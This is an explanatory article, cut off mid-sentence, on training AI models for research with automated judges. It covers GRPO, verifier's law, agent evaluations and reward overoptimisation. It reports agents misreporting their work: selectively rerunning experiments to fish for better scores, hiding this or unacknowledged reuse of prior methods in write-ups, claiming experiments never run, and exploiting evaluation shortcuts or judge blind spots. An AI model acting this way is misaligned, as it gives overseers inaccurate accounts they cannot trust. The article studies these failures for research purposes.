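# Automated judges of research quality and reinforcement learning on AI research

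## How would a model be trained to do AI research, and what does the judge do?

An automated judge of research quality is a program that scores or ranks research or research proposals. Some judges are language models, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, which read a research plan or paper and grade it. Others run the proposed experiment and measure how much the result improved. Researchers use these judges to pick out promising experiments and to compare AI systems that do research, and have begun to use them to train models.

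The model would be trained by reinforcement learning. It attempts a task, the judge scores the attempt, and the training procedure adjusts the model's weights (the billions of numbers that determine its output) to make high-scoring attempts more likely. The model being trained is called the policy, and the score is called the reward. Developers have used this method to make language models much better at mathematics and programming. Some researchers think models lag behind in AI research mainly because nobody has a reliable judge for it.

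### One round of training

In *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026), for example, the policy receives a description of a small language model to be improved: its size, its training budget, the current training recipe, and the results of earlier attempts. It then proposes a change to the recipe, and a second language model, the builder, turns the proposal into code. The gain is the resulting drop in the small model's validation loss, which measures how badly it predicts text it did not see in training.

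A typical proposal changes how the learning rate (the size of the training steps) falls towards the end of a run. Lin and colleagues report that in earlier experiments this change improved all 15 runs on the OLMo-3 family of models, but only one of eight on the Marin family, whose recipe already lowered the rate to zero. The policy therefore has to learn which changes suit which models.

A raw score is hard to use by itself, because a gain that is excellent on one task may be mediocre on another. Shao, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *DeepSeekMath*, dealt with this by comparing attempts at the same task. Their algorithm, group relative policy optimisation or GRPO, samples several outputs, scores each one and subtracts the group's average score. The difference is the output's advantage:

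*advantage = reward − average reward of the group*

Training makes outputs with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. The original algorithm also divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's scores. This can make training unstable, because scores barely differ on a very easy or very hard task, and dividing by a tiny standard deviation inflates the differences (Murphy, 2024, *Reinforcement Learning*). Later versions omit the division, as do Lin and colleagues and the example below.

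Suppose the policy writes four proposals for one task, and their true gains are +2, +1, 0 and −3. The average is zero, so the advantages are the same four numbers. If the judge mistakenly scores the last proposal as +3, the average rises to 1.5 and the advantages become +0.5, −0.5, −1.5 and +1.5, so training most strongly reinforces the only harmful proposal.

The table shows a single update for each case, starting from a policy that is equally likely to write any of the four proposals. In this example, the update multiplies each proposal's probability by *e* to the power of 0.2 times its advantage, then rescales the probabilities to add up to one. The step size of 0.2 is arbitrary.

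| Proposal | True gain | Advantage, accurate judge | Probability after update | Advantage, judge misreads D | Probability after update |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +2 | +2 | 35% | +0.5 | 27% |
| B | +1 | +1 | 29% | −0.5 | 22% |
| C | 0 | 0 | 23% | −1.5 | 18% |
| D | −3 | −3 | 13% | +1.5 | 33% |

The average true gain of the policy's proposals rises from zero to about +0.60 with the accurate judge, but falls to about −0.23 with the misreading. The error on proposal D also affects B. It raises the group's average score, which puts B below average and makes the policy less likely to propose B, a real improvement.

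Lin and colleagues saw something very close to this. Their judge was a language model that predicted gains without running the experiments, and it overrated a change to how much text models in the NanoChat family process between weight updates during training. The judge scored the change between +0.7 and +1.25, but its real value on the same scale was about −1.46. In a version of the experiment where nobody corrected the judge, the share of NanoChat training proposals containing this change rose from about 30% to 79% within 64 training steps. Continued training against a judge with such errors leads to overoptimisation, in which the judge's score keeps rising while real quality stalls or falls.

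### Why mathematics and coding came first

Mathematics and programming suit the method because a simple program can check the answers. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) describes how the Chinese company trained a model this way. For mathematics problems with a known result, the model had to put its final answer in a fixed format, such as a box, and a rule compared it with the correct one. For competition programming, a compiler ran the model's code against prepared test cases. Training took 10,400 steps, each with 512 answers (16 per question), for a total of more than five million scored answers. On the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, the model's average accuracy on a single attempt rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

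For these reasoning tasks, the company avoided neural networks trained to score answers because it had observed that they were susceptible to reward hacking during large-scale training, in which the policy finds unintended ways to score well. A rule that compares two numbers gives the policy far fewer ways to do this.

Research proposals are more expensive to check. Lin and colleagues estimate that training one model of 486 million parameters on 8 billion tokens (word fragments) takes about 45 hours on a current high-end chip. A modest reinforcement learning run would need scores for 25,600 proposals. If each took 45 hours to test, running every experiment would take about 1.15 million chip-hours and cost more than $16 million.

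Even with unlimited computing power, much of research would have no known answer to check against. Open-ended research has no agreed metric fixed in advance, and choosing the question and the standard of evidence is part of the work. Fei, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch*, built 100 research tasks from published papers, and only 30 of the tasks had an explicit target, such as a published record to beat. In the other 70, nothing in the environment showed the AI system whether it was making progress. *Design the Feedback, Not Just the Reward* (2026) adds that open-ended tasks in general may have many valid answers, each of which may meet only part of the request.

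In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) took the central questions of two unpublished papers and gave each to an agent, a language model that works through a task in many steps by running code and using tools. Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 of model use, and computing time for experiments. The researchers who wrote the unpublished papers then graded the agents' papers as if for a leading conference. The agents handled all the engineering, including hundreds of experiments, with almost no human help, but both of their papers were clear rejections, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

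The agents' mistakes were mostly errors of judgement. One agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. Both agents dropped their more ambitious ideas after tests on small, hand-picked or artificial datasets. One agent tried a handful of signals, found that none worked, and concluded that no useful signal existed, which the reviewer called "a huge leap". The sample was only two papers, and the reviewers knew that an AI system had written them. A repeat of one experiment with a different model, GPT-5.6 Sol, produced nearly all the same failures.

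Code that runs can also be wrong. *FIRE-Bench* (2026), which tests whether agents can rediscover published findings, lists errors such as skipping a necessary normalisation of the data or extracting the wrong answer from a model's output. A program with one of these errors still finishes normally and prints a number. Fei and colleagues found that some failures are not visible in the final report, because the agent claims a result that its own code does not produce or describes a method that it never ran. A judge therefore has to assess the question, the design, the code and the conclusion separately, because a good mark on one is weak evidence about the others.

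### Four kinds of judge

The most direct judge runs the experiment. Si, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research*, built a system that takes an idea written in ordinary language, has a language model turn it into code, finds free processors, runs the training and returns the measured result. One of their two research problems was to find a better way of teaching mathematics to a small model, and the reward was the small model's accuracy on a fixed set of questions. A reward measured by running the experiment is called an execution reward. It comes closest to the answer-checking that worked for mathematics, but it needs a metric chosen in advance, and every score takes computing time.

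A judge can also predict an experiment's result without running it. In *Language Models as AI Research World Models*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) give a language model the details of an experimental set-up, a proposed change and any records of past experiments, and ask it for the expected gain as a number. They call such a predictor a research world model. Each score takes one call to a language model, whereas an execution reward might take a full training run, but the predicted gain may be wrong.

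Some judges grade an idea or plan without estimating any measured outcome. In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025) used a language model to extract research goals from published papers, each with a rubric of ten criteria specific to that goal. One goal asks for a method that automatically improves the instructions language models read before using software tools. Its rubric requires, among other things, that the method work without manual intervention and determine automatically when to stop editing. The grader checks a plan against each criterion, and the share of criteria satisfied forms the main part of the reward. The human researchers who set the goal remain responsible for judging novelty and value. *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (2026) addresses novelty and value with a judge that learned from citations to pick the better of two papers.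 That judge then guides the training of a model that proposes ideas.

The last kind of judge reviews a finished paper, ideally with its code. *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (2026) presents The AI Scientist, a system that takes a project from idea to manuscript, and an automated reviewer that predicts whether a conference would accept a paper. A judge that read only the manuscript would miss the hidden failures that Fei and colleagues describe, so their judge also reads the logs, code and data.

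These judges differ in how much information they have when they give a score. A judge can grade a plan before anyone spends money or time on experiments, but the grade doesn't show whether the idea works. A judge of finished work can examine every stage, but only after the project has used all its time and money. Measurement gives the most reliable score, but it applies only when the research question can be answered with a number.

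### Training on a judge and searching with one

A judge can also be useful without changing any model's weights. Si and colleagues used their system both with and without training. In their evolutionary search, a language model wrote a batch of 50 or 80 ideas and the system ran them. For the next batch, the model wrote some new variants of ideas that had beaten the baseline, which were included in its prompt, and some ideas unlike the earlier ones. The search repeated this for about ten rounds and produced a list of ideas with their results, leaving the language model unchanged. In their reinforcement learning experiment, they used the same kind of measured score to update the weights of the model that wrote the ideas. This produced a different model, which could in principle apply what it had learned to new problems.

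Selection is simpler still. Wang and colleagues used their predictor to choose three of 16 proposals, assuming that a laboratory could run only three. They did not use the choice to train the model that wrote the proposals.

A wrong score does more damage in training than in choosing which experiments to run. If the judge picks a bad proposal for testing, the laboratory wastes one run but learns the true result. In reinforcement learning, a model rewarded for a bad proposal writes more like it, and the judge is likely to overrate those too. This continues until someone runs some of the experiments and corrects the judge. A judge that is good enough for choosing experiments may therefore be too weak to train on.

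### Capabilities research and alignment research

Capabilities research makes AI systems able to do more, or cheaper to run. Alignment research tries to make them pursue what their developers and users intend, and to check that they do.

Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) divides the work along similar lines. Its examples of capabilities research include making language models more efficient and improving reinforcement learning algorithms. It splits alignment research into "alignment capabilities", which develops new methods for training systems to be more helpful, honest and harmless, and "alignment science", which studies whether systems really are aligned, how well those methods work, and how far their success would carry over to more capable systems. Alignment science includes mechanistic interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings.

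Capabilities and alignment research overlap. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers, makes models better behaved and also easier to sell. People who work on AI safety have long argued over whether developing it counted as safety research. Anthropic holds that it did, partly because later alignment methods built on it. The measured rewards described above belong more clearly to capabilities, since validation loss and accuracy on mathematics problems both measure what a model can do.

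## Why might a reliable judge be the missing piece?

The case for building a research judge combines claims from several authors:

1. Models improve quickly at tasks where a computer can check success cheaply.
2. They can already do most of the engineering in AI research, such as writing code, running experiments and fixing what breaks.
3. They still lack judgement about what to try and about when a result is good.
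4. Reinforcement learning could teach them this judgement if every attempt received a trustworthy score.
5. Open-ended research has no such score, so the missing score is what holds automated research back.

The first premise comes from *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, by the AI researcher Jason Wei (2025). Kirgis and colleagues supply most of the next three, although two leaders of their project, Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, doubt that AI will soon improve itself at runaway speed. Anthropic has remarked that the bottleneck is moving to the design of evaluations, which is close to the conclusion.

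The conclusion follows only if nothing else holds research back as much as the lack of a reliable judge. If models lack both judgement and computing time, for instance, a perfect judge would help less than the argument suggests.

### Verifier's law

Some tasks are much easier to check than to do. A sudoku takes a long time to solve, but anyone can check a finished one in moments. Wei argues that the ease of training AI on a task is "proportional to how verifiable the task is", and calls this verifier's law. He lists five conditions that make a task trainable, all of which are hard to meet in open-ended research.

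| Condition | Wei's wording | Open-ended AI research |
|---|---|---|
| Objective truth | "everyone agrees what good solutions are" | Expert reviewers often disagree |
| Fast to verify | "any given solution can be verified in a few seconds" | One experiment can take hours or days |
| Scalable to verify | "many solutions can be verified simultaneously" | Each experiment needs its own processors |
| Low noise | "verification is as tightly correlated to the solution quality as possible" | Results vary from run to run, and a good number can come from a bad method |
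| Continuous reward | "easy to rank the goodness of many solutions for a single problem" | Easy with an agreed metric, hard without one |

On the first condition, Kirgis and colleagues cite two experiments at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, in which two committees reviewed the same papers. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions to accept or reject.

Wei's evidence for the law is that most AI benchmarks are easy to verify and that AI has solved most of them. This is suggestive, but he also notes that benchmarks that failed the first four conditions would struggle to become popular. There are therefore few hard-to-check tasks for comparison, so "proportional" is best read as a rule of thumb.

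He also points out that checking can be much harder than proposing. Anyone can suggest a new diet in one sentence, but finding out whether it benefits people would take years, and many scientific hypotheses are similar. But preparation can make checking easier, as the answer keys and test cases used to train DeepSeek-R1 did. A research judge is an attempt at the same kind of preparation. Its developers do the laborious work once, by writing rubrics or collecting experimental results. The judge can then score thousands of proposals quickly and in parallel, but its scores might still be too noisy.

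### How much of the engineering can models do?

AI agents have quickly become better at carrying out experiments. *EXP-Bench* (2025) took 461 tasks from 51 leading AI papers and found that agents completed only 0.5% of the full experiments, although they scored 20–35% on individual aspects such as the design or the code. About a year later, the agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested overcame every technical obstacle except one bug in the software that connected the model to its tools.

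AI companies describe a similar change. Anthropic writes in *When AI builds itself* that it is delegating a growing share of AI development to AI systems. According to *Reading Anthropic on Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), a summary of that post, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code Anthropic merged as of May 2026, while research taste and alignment remained the hardest parts for AI. OpenAI had GPT-5.6 Sol carry out the later stages of training a smaller model, Luna. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that OpenAI's researchers ran more experiments per person once they had the new model, though the company acknowledges that its usage figures do not directly measure research progress.

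Researchers disagreed early on about how much such engineering skill would matter. In 2024, six participants in Epoch AI's *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D* predicted that systems that passed the tests they suggested, which included writing and debugging experiments, would automate a significant part of the work. Two were more sceptical because research relies on more open-ended tasks.

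### The shadow evaluations

To test those open-ended tasks, Kirgis and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions of two unpublished papers, a method they call shadow evaluation. The agent cannot look up the answers, and the graders have already spent months on the questions.

The two papers were submissions to NeurIPS 2026. One was about whether developers can split a language model's personality into separate traits and control them by changing the model's weights. The other was about an alarm for when a model for tables of data is losing accuracy because the incoming data has changed. The agents' two rejected papers scored 2 out of 6 for the one on personality and 1 for the one on the alarm. Before the runs, the median estimate among twelve of the study's collaborators was a 30% chance of a "weak accept" or better.

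The agents' logs showed five recurring failures:

- They misjudged the standard for publishable research, especially when choosing data.
- When reviews criticised the design of an experiment, they added caveats to the paper and left the design alone.
- They did not start again after an approach failed. The agent working on the alarm had rejected all six of its ideas within 14 hours. It then wrote a paper arguing that no such alarm could work, with about 110 hours still to go.
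- They had little sense of their resources. Both left more than half of their model budget unspent, and one declared the project complete seven hours before the deadline, shortly after its own reviewer had rejected the paper again.
- They lost track of instructions. Both papers broke the nine-page limit, and one agent never used the paid review available to it.

Weak data, cosmetic revisions and a reluctance to start again are failures of research judgement, and they support the third premise. The lack of a reliable judge doesn't explain why an agent breaks a page limit, which a short program can check, or ignores a budget that it can look up. The study's authors also disagree on the cause. Some blame a lack of creativity, while others think the agent became locked into its first conclusions.

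Each agent could also have its drafts judged by a copy of the model acting as a referee and by three outside reviewing tools. Their reviews included many of the objections that the human experts later made, but buried them among minor complaints, and the agents gave all the complaints similar weight. The alarm paper went through ten rounds of review and revision, and each ended in a "weak reject".

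Kirgis and colleagues see a gap between how well models criticise research and how well they produce it. They write that a reliable verifier "could drive quick progress using reinforcement learning", which is the fourth premise. But their data cannot show that the AI reviewers were reliable, because both papers were bad and a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked just as good. *A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026) describes a similar gap in a much larger study, in which 936 agents run by 35 laboratories reviewed each other's work over twelve weeks. The agents reliably found mistakes when they ran the code, but they produced few new ideas.

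### InnovationEval

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes InnovationEval, a test from the research group Epoch AI that asks an agent to invent a new method for post-training, the stage that follows a language model's initial training on large amounts of text. The agents had a score to beat, and the comparison was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a method from a recent human-written paper in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol had not seen the SDPO paper. Each had 3,000 hours on GPUs, the chips used for AI training, and no internet access.

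On a generous reading, GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain over a strong existing method. But it made training much slower, and with similar training times it achieved 15%. Even this small gain seems to have come from copying older methods. Fable 5's method brought no improvement.

Both agents claimed more than they had achieved. They repeated nearly identical training runs, which let chance produce a better score. If scores follow a bell curve, the best of five runs of an unchanged method will on average score about 1.2 standard deviations above the method's true mean. Both agents recognised the problem in their transcripts and went ahead. Fable 5 described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", meaning saved versions of the model, and mentioned them only in passing in its write-up. GPT-5.6 Sol left its own repeats out. In their write-ups, both agents also dwelt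 on mechanisms that had little effect, and they barely acknowledged the earlier work behind them.

GPT-5.6 Sol had behaved better in the repeat of the shadow evaluation, where it recorded its hypotheses in advance and reported a negative result. It may have behaved worse in InnovationEval because it had a score to raise, but one run of each is weak evidence. If the score was the cause, a judge that rewards high scores without checking how they were achieved would make the problem worse.

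InnovationEval also complicates the argument about the missing score, because its agents could measure their progress and still failed. This result is consistent with verifier's law, since the law concerns training and a project that takes thousands of GPU-hours can't be checked in seconds. The second premise holds up less well. Fable 5 did not match the published result of the SDPO paper even when Epoch AI gave it the paper's text. Agents can get experiments to run, but getting a known method to work is harder for them. Owen and Bye conclude that carrying out ideas remains a bottleneck alongside having them.

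### Results with newer models

Epoch AI repeated InnovationEval with GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, which are newer than Opus 4.8, GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5. The newer models' training data probably included the SDPO paper, so the repeats provide little evidence of their ability to invent. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding SDPO, which its write-up did not mention. Fable 5.1 also tried SDPO, but gave up after several disappointing experiments.

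Newer models also fall short on other open-ended tests. Le Fil IA's *Neuf agents d'IA testés en recherche autonome sur des questions ouvertes* (2026) reports on nine agents that worked on open questions from US national laboratories. None of their 135 papers met all the experts' requirements, and 114 failed an integrity check, in several cases because the agent claimed experiments it never ran. GPT-6 Astra did best. According to Radar Digital's *FrontierML* (2026), five models missed the target on 25 machine learning challenges that gave agents 12 hours to develop their own experiments and metrics.

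The newest models in these comparisons are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that neither met Epoch AI's standard for an employee on the organization's own work tasks. The tasks include graphic design as well as planning research projects, so the results are only a rough guide to research ability.

The results look very different where a metric exists. In *ScientistTwo*, Nam, Yoon and colleagues (2026) tested their agent on 107 problems from recent leading AI publications. It beat the best human result on 86 of them, and its average improvement across the set was 25.2%. They reran the code to confirm the reported numbers and checked the solutions for reward hacking. They also report that two automated reviewers rated the agent's papers above the average for accepted conference papers. This is weaker evidence because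 one of those reviewers, the Stanford Agentic Reviewer, was the most lenient tool in the shadow evaluations, where it recommended accepting early drafts of papers that the human experts later rejected.

The contrast between measurable and open-ended problems is what we would expect if a reliable judge were the missing piece. But open-ended problems also tend to require more originality and longer projects, so the contrast alone doesn't show that the lack of a score is the cause.

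### Other possible bottlenecks

**Computing time.** Experiments at the scale of leading models are expensive. OpenRSI, a project that turns real model development into tests for agents, lists a task that needs 18,432 hours on H100 chips for a single run. That is about six times the whole InnovationEval allowance. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, name computing power among the limits that could remain once agents have better judgement, and cite Amdahl's law. If some part of the work takes a share *p* of the total time and becomes *s* times faster, then

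*overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)*

If choosing and writing up experiments took up half of research time and became a hundred times faster, research would not quite double in speed. A good judge could ease the limit on computing by cutting wasted runs, so the two explanations overlap. Computing time was probably not the main problem in the shadow evaluations, because the two main agents left so much of their budgets unspent. But in the repeat, GPT-5.6 Sol spent its $3,000 in just over two days, mostly on trying out hypotheses, which left little for larger experiments.

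The missing piece might instead be knowledge of past experiments. Experienced researchers remember what failed, and much of this is never published. For example, a model could hardly work out from general principles that Lin and colleagues' learning-rate change suits OLMo-3 but rarely helps Marin. Wang and colleagues found that records of past experiments improve a model's predictions. On this view, laboratories should first collect and share their results, including failures. A judge might also need those records.

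Research agents may produce too few different ideas for reinforcement learning to build on, because it can only strengthen what the policy already produces at least occasionally. *Beyond Final Scores* (2026) examined 252 solutions by research agents, each the best of three attempts by one model at one task. Only three (1.2%) contained a genuinely novel approach, while 16 exploited shortcuts in the evaluation.

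Suppose a developer trained a policy with 16 attempts per task, and each attempt had an independent 1.2% chance of being novel. About 82% of the groups of 16 would contain no novel attempt. A perfect judge of novelty would give every attempt in such a group the same score, so every advantage would be zero and the policy would learn nothing from the group. A judge that gave partial credit would do better, which is why Wei's condition of a continuous reward matters.

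More variety may not be enough, though. *Can LLM Agents Discover?* (2026) measured how much each new solution differed from the participant's earlier ones. Across both human and AI participants, this kind of creativity fell over successive attempts while performance rose, and the two were not reliably linked.

Better judgement might simply come with greater general ability. One sign of this comes from a contest to train a small image classifier as fast as possible. *fable is sota at cifar speedrun and specification gaming* reports that Fable added new ideas to the leading solution. The older Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 could add none, and instead fell back on an earlier solution and mostly shortened its training schedule. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, report that Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra also earned high partial scores on Epoch AI's broader work tasks, averaging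 65%.

The evidence on originality is less encouraging. In *Beyond Final Scores*, novel approaches did not cluster in the highest-performing models. The classifier contest had a clear metric, so progress there may not carry over to questions without one.

### How to tell these explanations apart

Researchers could change one thing at a time while keeping the agent and the questions the same. Experts would then grade the papers without knowing which version had written each one.

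| Possible bottleneck | Experiment | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Judgement | Run every idea in a large batch, including those the agent would have dropped | The batch contains strong ideas that the agent ranked low |
| Computing time | Give the agent ten times the budget | Quality rises with no other change |
| Knowledge of past experiments | Add a searchable archive of successes and failures | The agent chooses better experiments |
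| Diversity | Require ideas that differ from each other | The best idea in the batch improves, even if the average falls |
| General ability | Swap in a newer model that had no special training on research | The newer model does better on open-ended questions |

The experiment on judgement is the most informative because it shows how much a perfect judge could add. Even a perfect judge can't help by picking from a batch with no good ideas. But if the agent passed over good ideas in the batch, a judge could find them immediately, and training on that judge might teach the agent to find them itself.

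The comparison of newer models is hard to run from outside an AI company because companies seldom disclose everything they train on. A model that seems to have gained judgement through general progress may have been trained with a private research judge. A laboratory could avoid this problem by training copies of one model itself, some with an accurate judge and some with a deliberately degraded one. It would then test all the copies on open-ended questions that neither judge had scored. If both groups did equally well, the judge's accuracy would not be what was limiting their performance.

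## How accurate must a judge be before training on it helps?

A judge must be more reliable for training than for choosing experiments. How much more reliable depends mainly on whether the policy can find and exploit the judge's errors, and average accuracy is a poor indicator of that.

### Choosing the best of many proposals

Suppose a judge scores *n* proposals and the laboratory runs the one with the highest score. Put both the scores and the true quality on a scale where the average proposal is at 0 and one standard deviation is 1. Suppose also that score and quality are jointly normal: each follows a bell curve, and quality rises in a straight line with the score, with bell-shaped scatter around the line. If their correlation is *r*, a proposal with score *s* has an expected quality of *r × s*. For the winning proposal, this gives

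*expected true quality = r × m(n)*

where *m(n)* is the expected maximum of *n* independent draws from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. It is about 1.77 for 16 draws and 3.24 for 1,000.

A good judge with *r* = 0.9 that chooses from 16 proposals finds one about 1.59 standard deviations above average. A weak judge with *r* = 0.5 that chooses from 1,000 does about as well, at about 1.62. A weak judge can therefore match a good one if it is easy to generate many more proposals.

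The number of proposals needed rises quickly as *r* falls, though, because *m(n)* grows only about as fast as the square root of the logarithm of *n*. A judge with *r* = 0.3 would need around ten million proposals to reach the same result.

Studies often report a judge's accuracy as the share of pairs in which it picks the better item. Under the same assumptions, the conversion is

*pairwise accuracy = 1/2 + arcsin(r)/π*

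with the arcsine in radians. The judge gets a pair right when the difference in score has the same sign as the difference in quality. These two differences are also jointly normal with correlation *r*, and the formula gives the probability that their signs agree.

| Correlation *r* | Pairwise accuracy | Expected quality, best of 16 | Expected quality, best of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0 | 0 |
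| 0.3 | 60% | 0.53 | 0.97 |
| 0.5 | 67% | 0.88 | 1.62 |
| 0.7 | 75% | 1.24 | 2.27 |
| 0.9 | 86% | 1.59 | 2.92 |
| 0.95 | 90% | 1.68 | 3.08 |

The conversion also assumes no ties and that each pair is drawn at random from one population of proposals. A judge will score higher than the conversion predicts on a test that pairs clearly good work with clearly bad work. Proposals are harder to rank when a policy produces ones of similar quality. For the judge with *r* = 0.9, if a policy's proposals vary only half as much in quality while the judge's errors stay the same size, the correlation falls to 0.72 and pairwise accuracy drops from 86% to 76%.

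### Rare, large errors

The selection formula assumes that the judge's errors follow a bell curve, so very large errors are rare. Suppose the judge with *r* = 0.9 also has a blind spot, and gives one proposal in 1,000 a score far above all the others, whatever its quality. The blind spot hardly matters with 16 candidates, where the winner's expected quality is 1.56. The expected quality rises to about 2.04 with 100 candidates, then falls to 1.07 with 1,000. With 5,000 it is close to zero, because a misjudged proposal nearly always wins. Yet the blind spot lowers the judge's accuracy on random pairs by less than a tenth of a percentage point, so an ordinary accuracy test would probably not reveal it.

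Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) studied the extreme version of this problem in *Catastrophic Goodhart*. Developers often penalise a policy for its KL divergence, a measure of how far its outputs have moved from those of the original model. They proved that this penalty can fail when the judge's errors are heavy-tailed, with extreme errors much more common than under a bell curve. Some policies then earn an arbitrarily high reward while being no better than the original model. The reward models they measured seemed to have light-tailed errors, but they warn that future sources of reward may not. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) proposes a penalty based on Rényi divergence instead, which rules out this kind of unlimited growth in reward.

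Even a simple pass-or-fail check limits how much extra attempts can help. In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) studied models that keep writing programs until one passes a set of tests. More attempts cannot lower the chance that a passing program is wrong. When wrong programs were penalized, the best number of attempts was often below ten.

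### Random errors and exploitable errors

For judges that only accept or reject, Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, derived a threshold for training. It depends on

*J = share of good answers accepted − share of bad answers accepted*

Training makes good answers more common if *J* is positive, makes them rarer if *J* is negative, and has no systematic effect if *J* is zero. When *J* is positive, the judge's errors mainly slow training. At *J* = 0.5, training needs roughly twice as many steps as with a perfect judge. When the team added random errors to the scores of a small model learning to write Python, the direction of training changed at *J* = 0, as predicted.

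By this standard, any judge better than chance is accurate enough. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, found a similar tolerance for errors in an 8-billion-parameter model that was also learning Python. They picked groups of attempts at random and reversed the test results for each whole group. With 20% of groups reversed, the model scored within one percentage point of what it achieved with error-free training, and with 30% within about two, though the confidence intervals include larger losses. At 40%, its performance dropped substantially.

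Reversing a group's results flips the sign of every advantage in that group, so reversing a share *p* of groups multiplies the average advantage by (1 − 2*p*). At 20%, the policy still receives 60% of the signal. Reversing the results of individual attempts seemed to do more harm at the same error rate, since this scrambles the ranking within a group.

These errors were random each time, however, whereas a language model judge tends to overrate the same kinds of proposal again and again.

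Suppose half of a policy's proposals are sound and the judge accepts 90% of these. It accepts every flawed proposal that contains a particular trick and rejects all other flawed proposals. Only one flawed proposal in 100 contains the trick, so *J* starts high, at 0.89. The table applies the update rule from the first section's example to the average reward of each type of proposal.

| Updates | Sound | Flawed, with trick | Other flawed | Judge's average score | *J* |
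|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.5% | 49.5% | 0.46 | 0.89 |
| 34 | 98% | 2% | 0.2% | 0.90 | 0.00 |
| 230 | 50% | 50% | 0% | 0.95 | −0.10 |
| 400 | 3% | 97% | 0% | 1.00 | −0.10 |

At first, training works very well and removes the ordinary flawed proposals. But proposals that use the trick always earn 1, while sound ones earn 0.9 on average, so the ratio of trick proposals to sound ones grows by about 2% with each update, and trick proposals eventually outnumber sound ones. *J* falls even though the judge hasn't changed, because almost all the remaining flawed proposals contain the trick. Real quality peaks exactly when *J* reaches zero, but the judge's scores keep rising steadily.

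*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) describes experiments with deliberate blind spots of this sort. When the word "python" always got wrong answers accepted, training collapsed. When it worked 80% of the time, training was much slower but did not fully collapse, and at 50% the model stopped exploiting it. In the example, too, if the judge accepted the trick only 80% of the time, sound work would receive a higher reward and training would come to favor it.

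*Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of such experiments, reaches the same general conclusion. Random errors mostly delay learning, although they also lower the final result when the training budget is fixed. False acceptances that a policy can exploit make training plateau or collapse. Averages can also hide problems on particular tasks. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026), incomplete software tests did not make wrong programs more common overall, but close to half of the undeserved reward went to programs with real bugs, mostly on a predictable set of tasks.

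Real language model judges can fall on either side of this line. Plesner and colleagues also replaced the software tests with models that predicted whether code would pass. The policy scored 0.49 on the real tests before training and 0.90 after training with error-free rewards. It reached 0.87 when trained with a 30-billion-parameter judge. With a 4-billion-parameter judge, it peaked at 0.70 and then fell to 0.65, while the score the judge gave it kept rising. Both judges accepted more than 90% of correct code, so that rate alone is not enough to predict the outcome. However, Plesner and colleagues trained with each judge only once.

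### The overoptimisation curves

Researchers had often seen this rise and fall before *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured it carefully. Human ratings were too expensive, so the OpenAI researchers replaced human raters with a 6-billion-parameter model and treated its scores as the true, or "gold", quality. They used this model to train smaller judges of 3 million to 3 billion parameters, then optimised a policy against each small judge and tracked the gold score.

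They measured the amount of optimisation by *d*, the square root of the KL divergence. If *R* is the gain in gold score, their two curves are

*best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)*

*reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β ln d)*

where *α* and *β* are constants fitted to the data, with different values for each method. In best-of-*n*, the judge picks the highest-scoring of *n* answers and the policy's weights stay the same.

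The best-of-*n* curve peaks where its slope, *α* − 2*βd*, is zero, which is at *d* = *α*/(2*β*). The gain there is *α*²/(4*β*). The KL divergence of best-of-*n* is ln *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*, so the peak corresponds to a particular number of candidates, *n*. With *α* = 1 and *β* = 0.2, values picked for illustration, the peak comes at about 1,400 candidates with a gain of 1.25, and more candidates would make the chosen answer worse. Halving *β* would double the peak gain. The reinforcement learning curve peaks at ln *d* = *α*/*β* − 1.

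Larger judges had a smaller *β*, so the policy could optimise against them for longer. A KL penalty had much the same effect as stopping early. The researchers chose the best-of-*n* formula using data for up to 1,000 candidates, and it then predicted the results for up to 60,000.

The selection formula alone cannot produce these peaks, because quality always rises with the judge's score when the two are jointly normal. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mostly to optimised answers becoming unlike anything in the judge's training data. A judge might learn that longer answers are better and keep rewarding length after extra length stops improving the answers.

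*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the formula for overoptimization in reinforcement learning also fits methods that train directly on people's preferences without a separate judge, so removing the judge does not avoid overoptimization.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, added the amount of data behind the judge, which the original curves had left without a clear formula. If *M* is the number of comparisons used to train the judge and *K* is the KL divergence that the policy may use, the achievable gain grows roughly as

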